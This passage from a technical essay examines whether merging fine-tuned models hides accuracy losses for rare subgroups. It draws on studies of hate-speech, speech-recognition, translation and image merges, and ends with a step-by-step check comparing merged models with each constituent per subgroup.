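On faces, the merged models had smaller gaps than full fine-tuning, although the EOD intervals for race overlap heavily. The merged models were also about 12 points less accurate. Since overall accuracy is a weighted average over the groups, at least one group must have lost about 12 points or more. Few users would prefer a merged model just because its errors were more evenly spread. One of the accuracy entries may be a mistake, because the merge of five race-specific models and the merge of two gender-specific models have the same interval to four decimal places, which is unlikely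 for two different merges.

### The scaling factor and the gap

For the hate-speech merges, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.8$ for gender and 0.5 for race, instead of averaging, because these values gave the highest accuracy on the training data. With seven gender groups, uniform averaging would mean $\lambda = 1/7$, or about 0.14. At 0.8, each group's update keeps 80% of its size, so it is diluted much less.

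They also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. For both gender and race, accuracy averaged over the groups peaked at 0.2, but the DPD and EOD were higher there. From about 0.3 upwards, accuracy on the gender data stayed competitive and both the DPD and EOD shrank, typically to below those of the jointly trained models. Choosing the merge with the highest average accuracy in this sweep would therefore have meant choosing one of the less fair ones. This matters for averaging in particular because 0.2 is close to the uniform average.

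The researchers explain the trend with an upper bound on the DPD:

$$\text{DPD} \le 2L\sum_g |\lambda_g - 1|\,\lVert\tau_g\rVert$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the task vector of group $g$, and $L$ limits how fast the model's output scores can change as its weights change. As stated, the bound shrinks as every $\lambda_g$ approaches 1. The proof measures distance from a balanced merge that it assumes has no gap. But it defines that merge as the base model plus the mean of the task vectors, so $\lambda_g = 1/G$ for $G$ groups, and the first factor in the sum should be $|\lambda_g - 1/G|$. The corrected bound is smallest at the uniform average, close to where the experiment found larger gaps, so it can't explain why the gaps shrank at higher values of $\lambda$.

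### Adding one group's update to a joint model

In another experiment, the researchers added a single group's task vector to the jointly fine-tuned model, at strengths from 0 to 1. They chose groups with large gaps under joint fine-tuning: men and women for gender, and Asian and Native American people for race. The constituents of each merge are the joint model and the group's specialist, but the experiment compares the merged model only with the joint model.

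The results differed by group. Adding the task vector for men slightly raised average accuracy and steadily lowered both gaps across the gender groups. The vector for Asian people also lowered both gaps. The vector for women improved accuracy for trans women, but the fairness measures for men tended to worsen as its strength increased. Adding the vector for Native Americans hardly changed average accuracy but raised both the DPD and EOD.

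That last result is the closest in the study to a hidden loss. Someone who added the update to help an underserved group and then checked only accuracy would have seen no problem. However, the update comes from a constituent trained on at most 153 texts, so it may be mostly noise. Wider gaps also don't show which group lost, or whether any did, because a gap can widen when one group gains more than another.

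### Speech recognition for 18 groups

In *InterCorrect*, Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied speech recognition, which is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Their system uses a small layer called a connector to join Whisper-large-v3, which encodes the audio, to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that writes the text. The researchers trained and merged only the connector.

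They used Fair-Speech, a dataset of spoken commands from people who gave their demographic details. It has 18 groups in five categories: four for age, two for gender, seven for ethnicity, three for socioeconomic background and two for first language. They trained the base connector on the whole training set, then fine-tuned a copy on each group's recordings and merged the 18 copies. Each speaker belongs to one group in every category, so they normally used each recording to train five of the copies. That makes dilution milder than in a merge of specialists whose data don't overlap.

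The base model's overall error rate was 7.38%, and the merged models' rates ranged from 6.38% to 6.77%, depending on the method. Average error fell in every category. The table shows the mean error rate over the groups in each category for the base model, the TIES merge, and the TIES merge after the best of the corrections described below.

| Category | Base | TIES | TIES with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
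| Age | 7.07 | 6.27 | 4.71 |
| Gender | 7.65 | 6.62 | 5.26 |
| Ethnicity | 6.84 | 6.08 | 4.77 |
| Socioeconomic background | 7.08 | 6.27 | 5.33 |
| First language | 6.65 | 5.88 | 4.91 |

It is not clear how much of the first improvement comes from merging. The constituents were trained further, though on no new data, and Bravo-Bravo and colleagues don't compare the merge with a base model given the same extra training on the pooled recordings. They also don't list the error rates of the 18 constituents, so a group's own connector may have worked better for that group than the merge did.

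Small differences between the merging methods probably mean little. Two of the methods, averaging the 18 connectors directly and task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/18$, are the same calculation. They should give identical models, yet their reported error rates are 6.43% and 6.38%.

### Correcting for people in two groups

Improving results for women and for older speakers doesn't guarantee an improvement for older women. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of groups from different categories whose merged model did badly on people who belong to both. For groups $i$ and $j$, they merged just those two constituents and computed a penalty:

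$$P_{ij} = W(\theta_{ij}) - \min\{W(\theta_i),\, W(\theta_j)\}$$

Here $W$ is the error rate on recordings from speakers in both groups, $\theta_{ij}$ is the merge of the pair, and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the two constituents. If the constituents have error rates of 6.0% and 6.8% on these speakers and the merge has 7.1%, the penalty is 1.1 points. This is the gap to the best constituent, with the sign reversed because a higher error rate is worse. The researchers used the penalty only to rank the pairs and don't report its values, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether merging harmed these speakers.

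They selected candidate pairs in two ways. First, they took the group in each category with the highest error rate under the base model, which gave five groups and ten possible pairs. Second, they took pairs whose task vectors were least similar in direction. In both cases, they then ranked the candidates by the penalty.

For each selected pair, they fine-tuned the merged pair further on the training recordings of speakers in both groups. The resulting change in the weights is the correction vector. They added a weighted sum of these vectors to the merge of all 18 constituents:

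$$\delta_{ij} = \hat\theta_{ij} - \theta_{ij}, \qquad \theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{global}} + \sum_{(i,j)}\lambda_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}$$

$\hat\theta_{ij}$ is the merged pair after the extra fine-tuning, and $\theta_{\text{global}}$ is the merge of all 18 constituents. The researchers tuned the coefficients $\lambda_{ij}$ on validation data.

With TIES, corrections for pairs from the groups with the highest error rates lowered the overall error rate from 6.42% to 5.13%. Corrections for randomly chosen pairs gave 6.48%, so extra fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain. But with plain averaging, task arithmetic, and DARE followed by TIES, no correction lowered the overall rate by more than about 0.12 points.

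An overall error rate can hide a large gain in a small group as easily as a loss. When Bravo-Bravo and colleagues corrected the plain average using pairs with dissimilar task vectors, the error rate for speakers in the targeted intersections fell by an average of 30%, but the overall rate fell only from 6.43% to 6.34%.

The researchers measured disparity in each category as the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. Most merges and corrections narrowed this gap compared with the base model. But the version with the lowest overall error rate, 5.13%, widened it for age and socioeconomic background, even though average error fell by a third in the first category and a quarter in the second.

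The gap widens whenever the best-served group improves by more points than the worst-served one. Suppose the three socioeconomic groups start with error rates of 6.6%, 7.0% and 7.6%, and end with 4.4%, 5.5% and 6.1%. The gap grows from 1.0 to 1.7 points, even though every group is better off. If they end with 3.9%, 4.3% and 7.8% instead, the worst-served group is worse off than before. The average is 5.33% in both cases, the same as the published average for the corrected model. Only the groups' separate error rates could show whether the worst-served group got worse or just improved less than the best-served one.

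### Speakers of different languages

Studies of multilingual models offer another test because they often give a score for each language. *One Model to Translate Them All* (2026) compares merged translation models with a model fine-tuned jointly on all the languages. The scores below are for translation from English and use BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The merged model was made with SCE, which, like TIES, drops weight changes with the minority sign.

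| Language | Joint | Merged | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.68 | 24.82 | 10% |
| French | 42.41 | 38.04 | 10% |
| Arabic | 15.66 | 12.69 | 19% |
| Ukrainian | 13.64 | 7.98 | 41% |
| Average | 24.84 | 20.89 | 16% |

BLEU scores for different languages aren't directly comparable, so the gap in points between French and Ukrainian has no clear meaning. The share of its score that each language lost is more informative, and it was largest for the language with the lowest joint score. An average loss of 16% would alert most developers to a problem, but wouldn't show that Ukrainian had lost four times as large a share of its score as German. The joint model performed about as well as models fine-tuned for the individual languages, so comparing the merged model with its constituents would probably give similar results here.

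The same study also included merges of models that translate from English into Indian languages, a task the base model already did poorly. The study describes the result as a catastrophic collapse. Such a loss severely affects speakers of these languages, but it isn't hidden, because any average over the languages would show it. With a stronger base model, the failure was less severe, but merging still lost most of the gains from fine-tuning.

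Merging instead narrowed the gap between Dutch and English in *Model Merging* (2026), which combined separate models for Italian, English, German and Dutch and tested them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In every language, the merged model was more accurate than the constituent for that language. It raised accuracy from 50% to 69% in Dutch and by 4 points in English, which had the highest score before the merge, so the gap shrank by 15 points.

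The difference between the tasks may explain much of this contrast. A science fact is the same in Dutch and English, so knowledge from all four constituents could help answer a Dutch question. Writing good Ukrainian depends far more on skills that only the Ukrainian constituent has been trained in, and averaging tends to weaken those. The two studies also used different base models and merging methods, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

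*Merge and Conquer* (2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the baseline. The study added language-specific weights to instruction-following models, either for one language at a time or for several together. The multilingual merges improved on the original models in almost every language, and their scores were generally more balanced across languages than those of the single-language merges. However, they typically scored below each single-language merge in its own language. A Basque speaker who switched to the multilingual merge would usually get better results than with the original model, but worse results than with the Basque merge.

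## When does averaging help rare groups?

Averaging weakens whatever the constituents don't share, including mistakes they don't share. If every constituent has learned to handle a rare group but each makes different random errors on it, the merged model can be more accurate on that group than any of them. Rare groups may gain more than common ones, because a model trained on few examples of a group tends to make more random errors on it.

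### Averaging out noise

In the linear scorer from earlier, a dialect word adds $r=3$ to a review's score and the rest of the review subtracts $b=1$. Suppose each constituent's score for a dialect review also contains a random error, because it trained on few such reviews. The errors are independent across constituents and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A constituent that has learned the word then scores +2 on average and gets 84% of these reviews right. Averaging four constituents that have all learned the word keeps the mean at +2 but halves the standard deviation to 1, because the standard deviation of an average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of the number of models. The merged model therefore gets 98% of these reviews right.

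By the same arithmetic, averaging hurts a group that the constituents usually get wrong. A constituent that hasn't learned the word scores −1 on average, but gets 31% of the reviews right because its errors sometimes push the score in the right direction. Averaging four such constituents lowers this to 16%, because their errors partly cancel.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive a general version for squared error. They consider $M$ models from the same training procedure with different random choices. The expected error of their average is

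$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{bias}^2\big] + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{var}] + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cov}] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

The bias is the error that remains in the mean prediction over all possible training runs, so adding models doesn't change it. The variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how far two runs deviate from it in the same way. Averaging four models removes three quarters of the variance if the runs deviate independently, since the covariance is then zero, but removes none of it if they always deviate together. The last term accounts for the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs, and it grows with the constituents' distance from their average in weight space.

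Suppose the squared bias is 0.02 for both a common group and a rare group, but the variance is 0.04 for the common group and 0.40 for the rare one. Averaging four independent models lowers the common group's error from 0.06 to 0.03 and the rare group's from 0.42 to 0.12.

Theory gives some reason to expect higher variance on rare inputs. Ramé and colleagues show that, for very wide networks and under further simplifying assumptions, variance increases as test inputs become less similar to the training inputs, because the training data then constrains the predictions less. They were concerned with entirely new kinds of image, but a rare group whose inputs differ from most of the training data is in a similar position.

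Their experiments used DomainBed, a collection of image datasets for testing networks on styles or settings missing from their training data. The best single network, chosen by validation accuracy, averaged 65.6%. A prediction ensemble of 20 networks scored 67.2%, averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 67.6%, and averaging 60 gave 68.0%. *Model soups* (2022), which popularised averaging models fine-tuned with different training settings, reports a similar pattern. One average of three networks beat the best of them by 1.2 points on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and by 4.2 points on test sets of less familiar images. However, neither study reports accuracy on rare groups within its test sets.

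Ramé and colleagues also tested a case where bias dominates. They trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the correct label, then tested them on digits whose colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time. The average of 20 networks scored 10.6%, about what a network would score by following colour alone. The best single network, chosen using images from the test distribution, scored 21.5%. At least one network therefore relied somewhat less on colour, and averaging it with the others lost that advantage.

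### How two wrong answers can average to a right one

Averaging can do better if the constituents rely on different misleading cues. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Both models are given a picture of a brown dog on grass.

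| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models correctly predicts "dog", even though each model alone is wrong. Both models give "dog" some score, so averaging preserves it. Their mistakes favor different animals, so averaging halves each wrong score.

Their theory extends this to many cues. Suppose each of two models uses two reliable cues and three misleading ones, with no cues in common. In unfamiliar pictures, each misleading cue independently points to the right class 40% of the time and to each of two wrong classes 30% of the time. A single model fails outright if all three misleading cues point to the same wrong class, which happens for 5.4% of pictures. The combined model has four reliable cues and six misleading ones. To outvote the reliable cues,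 at least five misleading cues must agree on a wrong class and the other must not support the right one. That happens for only 1.0% of pictures. (Both figures leave out ties.)

As in the dialect example, the models here don't share their reliable cues. Averaging doesn't hurt here because each model has reliable evidence about every picture, and all of that evidence supports the right answer. In the dialect example, only one constituent has any evidence that a review is positive. Lin and colleagues find a similar exception in their theory. If one model uses five reliable cues and its partner uses none, the combined model can perform worse than the better model alone.

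To test the effect of different cues, they used digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the label during training but often failed in the test. Two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and an ensemble of their predictions scored 78.6%. With one colour cue, which both networks learned, the ensemble gained little. A shared misleading cue should do more harm in averaged weights than in an ensemble, because averaging weights shrinks unshared reliable features more than ensembling does.

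Their main evidence on averaged weights comes from the image network CLIP. Averaging the original CLIP with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet gave 63.0% accuracy over five test sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.1% for the original and 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy. On ImageNet itself, the averaged model scored 81.7% and the fine-tuned copy 81.3%.

Despite these gains, averaging made predictions worse on some inputs. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both constituents had got wrong, as the theory predicts. But on about 0.5% of images, it was wrong where both had been right. On sketches and artistic renditions, it also did worse than the better constituent on the images that only one constituent had classified correctly. Its overall accuracy still rose because it corrected so many shared mistakes.

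Lin and colleagues attribute those losses to overconfidence in the fine-tuned model. On one set of difficult photographs, its confidence averaged over 70% but its accuracy was 37%, so its wrong answers could outweigh the original model's right ones. Fine-tuning with methods that discourage overconfidence raised average accuracy over the five test sets to 64.9%. A group that only the original model handles well is therefore at greater risk if the fine-tuned model is confidently wrong about it.

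### Rare classes in model soups

Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on rare classes directly in *LT-Soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP on versions of CIFAR-100 with different imbalance ratios and head-tail ratios. The imbalance ratio is the number of training images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest, and it was 50, 100 or 250. The head-tail ratio is the number of common classes divided by the number of rare ones, and it ranged from 19 (about 95 common classes and 5 rare ones) to 0.05 (roughly the reverse).

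An ordinary soup, which averages networks trained on the full imbalanced data, did better than a single fine-tuned network. But when most classes were rare, the soup favoured the common ones too much. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance in the data that all its constituents were trained on. A tendency that every constituent shares is bias in the formula above, and averaging can't remove it.

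LT-Soups, their alternative, changes the data before averaging. It builds a series of training subsets by cutting back the common classes, so that the imbalance ratio is 1 in the first subset, 2 in the next, then 4, 8 and so on. It fine-tunes networks on each subset and merges them one after another, starting from the original CLIP:

$$\theta_n \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n + \lambda\,\theta_{n-1}$$

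Here $\theta_{n-1}$ is the merge so far and $\theta_n$ is the next network, trained on a larger, more imbalanced dataset. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the new network gets 30% of the weight at each step. Finally, LT-Soups retrains only the classification layer on the full dataset, which recovers some accuracy on common classes.

The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks. Common classes have more than 100 training images, and rare classes have fewer than 20. "Single" means one fully fine-tuned network.

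| Dataset | Common: single | Common: soup | Common: LT-Soups | Rare: single | Rare: soup | Rare: LT-Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 88.1 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Places-LT | 49.9 | 51.7 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 70.7 |
| NIH-CXR-LT (chest X-rays) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 30.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 75.7 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.2 |

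The ordinary soup didn't reduce rare-class accuracy on any of the five datasets. It gained an average of 1.6 points on rare classes and 1.7 on common ones, so these results don't support the idea that rare classes benefit most. The rare-class gain ranged from 3.7 points on CIFAR-100-LT to none on the X-rays, where accuracy on classes of intermediate size fell by 1.3 points. LT-Soups gained far more on rare classes, 2.9 to 10.9 points over the single network.

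Another experiment separates the effect of averaging from that of the data. On a small version of ImageNet, a single network scored 83.4% on common classes and 67.7% on the others. Averaging 16 networks trained on the full data raised these to 85.9% and 73.0%. Averaging 16 networks trained on subsets with an imbalance ratio of 8 gave 81.0% and 75.0%, so reducing the imbalance improved accuracy on the smaller classes but lowered it on the common ones. LT-Soups scored 85.0% and 75.2%, nearly matching the full-data average on common classes and slightly exceeding the subset average on the others.

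These gains may owe more to undoing harm from fine-tuning than to reducing variance. CLIP could already recognise many of the rare classes, and fine-tuning on a few images can damage that ability. Subsampling and merging together brought the weights much closer to the original CLIP, with one measure of the distance falling from 35.4 to 12.7. A method that trained only a small set of added weights, and so also stayed close to CLIP, beat the ordinary soup on rare classes in all five benchmarks without averaging any networks. Averaging can therefore help a rare group in this way if the base model already had the skill.

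### Do prediction ensembles help the worst-served groups?

Prediction ensembles offer more direct evidence about subgroups. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks with the same data and settings but different random choices, then averaged their outputs. They compared the ten classes on which a single network did best with the ten on which it did worst. For one architecture on TinyImageNet, a 200-class image dataset, accuracy rose from 26.2% to 38.7% on the worst classes and from 89.2% to 90.3% on the best. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving as more were added.

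Choosing the worst classes by a single network's results probably exaggerates their gain. Some of those classes will have scored badly by chance, and another single network would do better on them. In an experiment on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the researchers defined the minority group in advance, which avoids this problem. Blond men made up less than 1% of the data. The ensemble raised accuracy on them from 9.4% to 21.8%, and accuracy on the whole task from 92.0% to 94.0%.

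The simple noise model would have predicted that averaging lowers accuracy on blond men, since a single network misclassified most of them. Accuracy improved instead. This is possible because averaging uses each network's probabilities rather than counting votes, so a few confident networks can outweigh several less confident ones. The ensemble still misclassified almost four in five blond men.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and protected group, using two face datasets and one of chest X-rays. Ensembling often helped the already better-served group more. When networks classified people as young or old, for example, the ensemble was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than its average member, but the gap between men and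 women in true positive rates grew by 1.7 points. Accuracy still rose for both groups in every task, even where the gap widened.

The two studies agree on the mechanism. An ensemble can improve on its members only where they disagree, and the group with more disagreement has more to gain. In one of Ko and colleagues' experiments, pairs of networks disagreed on 33% of images from the worst classes and 9% from the best. Schweighofer and colleagues measure diversity from the probabilities $p_n$ that $N$ networks give to the correct answer:

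$$\text{DIV} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n$$

If one network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the diversity is 0.51. If both give it 0.5, the mean probability is the same but the diversity is zero.

They then tested whether diversity among the networks causes unequal gains. They made two artificial groups from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input in the first group contained two different pictures of the same type of garment, and each input in the second showed one picture twice. Different networks could learn to rely on different pictures in the first group, so they disagreed more about it. Ensembling improved results for that group and left the other almost unchanged, which widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.0 to 13.3 points. So ensembling narrows a gap if the networks disagree more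 about the worse-served group, but may widen it if they disagree more about the better-served one.

Neither study's results necessarily apply to averaged weights. The networks normally started from different random weights, and averaging the weights of such networks often produces a model that doesn't work. Constituents from one base model are easier to average, but they may also disagree less, leaving less variance for averaging to remove. Ramé and colleagues found that more diverse constituents gave larger gains only up to a point. With an extreme range of training settings, the averaged model could do worse than its constituents. On unfamiliar images, their averaged weights were slightly more accurate than ensembles of the same networks, but they didn't check whether this held for rare groups.

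The networks in each ensemble also trained on the same examples, so most of their disagreement came from chance. Specialists train on different data and may disagree about a rare group because one of them has learned something that the others haven't.

### When the unshared part is knowledge

The noisy linear scorer can combine both effects. The table gives the percentage of dialect reviews classified correctly when one, two, three or all four constituents have learned the dialect word, with the same random errors as before.

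| Constituents that learned the word | Average over constituents | A constituent that learned it | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 44 | 84 | 40 |
| 2 of 4 | 57 | 84 | 69 |
| 3 of 4 | 71 | 84 | 89 |
| 4 of 4 | 84 | 84 | 98 |

When two of the four constituents have learned the word, the merged model beats the average constituent by 12 points but falls 15 points short of the two that learned it. When three have learned it, the benefit of removing noise outweighs the dilution. The crossover depends on the numbers chosen, but the pattern suggests that merging repeated runs of one recipe is safer than merging specialists, provided that most runs learn the rare skill. Constituents also share any skill the base model already had, unless fine-tuning destroys it. This may partly explain why merged speech recognisers had lower average error in every demographic category, since all 18 constituents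 came from a model trained on every group.

Averaging can dilute a feature that only some constituents have. This can help a rare group, as with the social biases that Zaman and colleagues reduced, or harm it, as with the dialect word. Conflicting shortcuts may also partly cancel, which could explain why Juneja and colleagues found no peak in diagnostic loss between BERT models with different reading strategies. Disagreement between constituents isn't enough on its own to predict whether a merge will remove an error or a skill. But if one constituent is clearly more accurate than the others on the rare group, its difference from them probably includes knowledge worth keeping.

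Constituents can also have similar accuracy on a rare group because they all trained on too few examples of it. Averaging them may remove some noise, as it did in the ordinary soups, but it doesn't remove their shared bias towards larger groups. Changing the training data of some constituents, as LT-Soups does, is then likely to help more than adding models trained on the same imbalanced data.

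## Which comparisons with the constituents reveal a hidden loss?

Finding a hidden loss requires comparing the merged model with every constituent on the same inputs, one subgroup at a time. Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy aren't enough, because both can rise even when the merged model does worse on a rare subgroup than one of its constituents. Most published evaluations compare whole tasks, and some compare the merged model only with the constituent that does best on average.

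### The check, step by step

1. Before merging, list the subgroups to test.
2. For each subgroup, decide how far the merged model may fall below the best constituent.
3. Run the base model, every constituent and the merged model on the same inputs, with the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. Save the result for each input as well as the totals.
4. Make a table of accuracy by model and subgroup.
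5. For each subgroup, compute the gap to the best constituent, the retention, the negative flips against each constituent and the loss barrier.
6. If a subgroup exceeds its tolerance, compare the merged model with joint fine-tuning and a prediction ensemble where possible.

The constituents' training data is a good guide to which subgroups to list. If only one constituent trained on legal questions, averaging is likely to dilute that skill, so legal questions need their own score. The developers should fix the list and the tolerances before seeing any results because, with enough subgroups, some scores will change by chance, and a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The tolerances must also allow for sampling error, which can be several points in a small subgroup.

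The test inputs should be different from those used to choose the averaging weights. If someone tries 20 merges and keeps the one that scores best on a set of inputs, its score on that set will probably be higher than its score on new inputs.

The merged model and its constituents need identical test settings because a language model's score can change with the wording of the prompt or the way a script extracts the answer. If the constituent's score comes from its published report and the merged model's from a new run, merging may not be the cause of the difference. Running one model twice shows how much the results vary when the weights stay the same.

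### An example with three groups

Suppose 96% of inputs are ordinary questions, 2% are in a dialect and 2% are about law. Constituent A was trained on the dialect and constituent B on law. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Ordinary (96%) | Dialect (2%) | Law (2%) | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81 | 55 | 58 | 80.0 | 55 |
| Constituent A | 90 | 85 | 62 | 89.3 | 62 |
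| Constituent B | 91 | 60 | 84 | 90.2 | 60 |
| Merged model | 92 | 70 | 71 | 91.1 | 70 |

The merged model has the highest overall accuracy and the highest worst-group accuracy. Each constituent is very weak on one group, and the merged model improves on both results. But it trails A by 15 points on dialect questions and B by 13 points on law.

Even a system that sent each question to the best constituent for its group would score lower overall than the merged model. Such a system would get 91% of ordinary questions right, 85% of dialect questions and 84% of legal ones, or 90.7% overall. The merged model's extra point on ordinary questions outweighs its losses on the two rare groups.

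The measures below describe the losses in different ways.

| Measure | Ordinary | Dialect | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the best constituent (points) | +1 | −15 | −13 |
| Retention of the best constituent's gain | 110% | 50% | 50% |
| Merged accuracy minus the constituents' mean (points) | +1.5 | −2.5 | −2 |

### Gap to the best constituent

For a subgroup $g$, let $a_{M,g}$ be the merged model's accuracy and $a_{t,g}$ the accuracy of constituent $t$. The gap is

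$$G_g = a_{M,g} - \max_t a_{t,g}$$

A negative gap means at least one constituent does better on the group than the merged model. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues used the same comparison, with the sign reversed, to rank pairs of speaker groups.

The gap can exaggerate a loss when there are many constituents, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose six constituents all have a true accuracy of 80% on a group with 200 test inputs. If their errors were independent, the best of the six would score about 83.6% on average, so a merged model with the same true accuracy would appear to trail by 3.6 points. In practice the constituents are tested on the same inputs, so their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller. Choosing the best constituent on half of the inputs and measuring the gap on the other half avoids the exaggeration.

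The gap can also miss a loss. If the merged model gains 10 points on half of the dialect questions and loses 10 on the other half, its gap for the dialect doesn't change.

### Retention

Retention measures how much of a constituent's improvement over a reference model survives the merge. With the base model's accuracy $a_{0,g}$ as the reference, it is

$$R_{t,g} = \frac{a_{M,g} - a_{0,g}}{a_{t,g} - a_{0,g}}$$

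On dialect questions, A scored 30 points higher than the base model, and the merged model scored 15 points higher than the base model, so the merge retained 50% of A's gain. A value of 0% means the merged model scores the same as the base model, and a negative value means it scores lower.

Normalised accuracy seems similar but makes the merged model look better. On the dialect, the merged model scores 70/85, or 82%, but even the base model, which learned nothing from A, would score 55/85, or 65%.

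Retention is unreliable when the constituent's gain is small. If a constituent improves by two points, a one-point change in the merged model changes retention by 50 percentage points. Retention also treats large and small losses alike, since 50% retention can mean losing one point of a 2-point gain or 20 points of a 40-point gain. Averaging retention over subgroups can also hide a loss, as in the example, where the average weighted by the number of inputs is about 108%.

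### Negative flips

Horoi and colleagues counted negative flips on training examples, but one can also count them on the test inputs of each subgroup. If subgroup $g$ has $n_g$ test inputs, the rate of negative flips against constituent $t$ is

$$\text{NF}_{t,g} = \frac{1}{n_g}\,\#\{\,i \in g : t \text{ is right on } i,\; M \text{ is wrong on } i\,\}$$

The change in accuracy from A to the merged model is the rate of positive flips (wrong answers that became right) minus the rate of negative flips (right answers that became wrong). If A gets 170 of 200 dialect questions right and the merged model gets 140, the drop of 30 could come from 30 negative flips and no positive ones, or from 50 negative and 20 positive. If most of the 50 negative flips concern the same topic, they may point to a smaller subgroup that nobody had listed.

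Flips can also show losses where accuracy has improved. On 9,600 ordinary questions, the merged model gets 192 more right than A. It might still get 400 questions wrong that A answered correctly, if it also corrects 592 of A's mistakes.

Some flips are due to chance rather than a lost skill. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and another model will often guess differently. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also disagree on many inputs, so the flip rate between them is a useful baseline. Inputs that every constituent gets right but the merged model gets wrong deserve particular attention, because dilution alone is unlikely to explain them.

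### A loss barrier for each subgroup

For a uniform average of $K$ constituents, the excess loss on a subgroup is

$$B_g = L_g(\theta_{\text{merged}}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} L_g(\theta_t)$$

With two constituents, one can also compute the loss barrier along the whole line between their weights, using only the subgroup's inputs. Loss can rise before any answer changes, so the barrier may show that the merged model has become less certain of its right answers while its accuracy still looks unaffected. A barrier can also appear when the merged model gives the same answers but its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

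The barrier mostly fails to detect dilution. In the example, the mean accuracy of A and B on the dialect is 72.5%, so the merged model is only 2.5 points below the mean but 15 points below A. A linear scorer trained with the usual loss never has a barrier, because its loss is a convex function of its weights. But averaging can still erase a skill that only one constituent has. A large gap with little or no barrier suggests dilution, while a high barrier suggests that the constituents' solutions conflict.

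### Is the best constituent a fair standard?

No single model in the example reaches 91% on ordinary questions, 85% on the dialect and 84% on law together. Whether these scores are the right baseline depends on which models people use now, as it does for gaps between groups of people.

The best constituent is the right standard if dialect speakers use A and lawyers use B. But if everyone uses B, dialect speakers gain 10 points and lawyers lose 13 by switching to the merged model. The merged model's gap to A on the dialect is then a further gain that dialect speakers miss, not a loss to any current user.

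The total number of correct answers may also matter. On 10,000 questions, the merged model gets 96 more ordinary questions right than B, but 30 fewer dialect questions than A and 26 fewer legal questions than B. A developer might reasonably accept that trade, especially if running both models and choosing between them would be too expensive.

Joint fine-tuning shows what one network can learn from the combined data. If a jointly trained model scored 91%, 84% and 83% on the three groups, one network could learn both skills, and merging would have caused most of the loss. If it scored only 71% on both rare groups, the best constituent might be too demanding a standard for one network of that size. The joint training may also have had too few examples of the rare groups, so a second run with more of them would be worthwhile. However, joint fine-tuning requires the training data from all the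 constituents.

A prediction ensemble combines the constituents' outputs and needs no other model. If it keeps 84% accuracy on the dialect while the merged model scores 70%, the constituents' outputs still contain the right answers, and combining the weights has lost them. If the ensemble also scores about 70%, the other constituents may be outvoting the one that handles the dialect well. The result depends on how the ensemble combines the outputs, so one ensemble can't show whether merging caused the loss.

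### What do published evaluations compare?

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests eight merging methods on eight versions of the Llama and Gemma language models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each version into five separate specialists, for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, and then merged the five with each method. The main score is normalised accuracy (or the equivalent for other metrics), which divides the merged model's result by the matching specialist's, averaged over the five categories. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance on the smaller pretrained models and over 90% on the larger ones. The score compares the merged model with the right constituent, but only in broad categories. The multilingual category, for example, combines many languages into one score.

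Even at this level, the average score can hide a severe loss. When five Llama-3.1-8B specialists were merged by uniform averaging, the merged model had a normalised score of 81.1% but followed the instructions in only 8.3% of the instruction-following prompts. Localize-and-Stitch, a method that transfers only the weight changes most relevant to each task, scored 37.3% on the same prompts with the same specialists, though its normalised score was only about 11 points higher, at 91.7%.

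The tables for each category list the merged models but not the specialists, so readers can't compute the gap between the two. He and colleagues did publish all 40 specialists, so anyone can run the missing comparisons, including on smaller subgroups. They give no error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computation.

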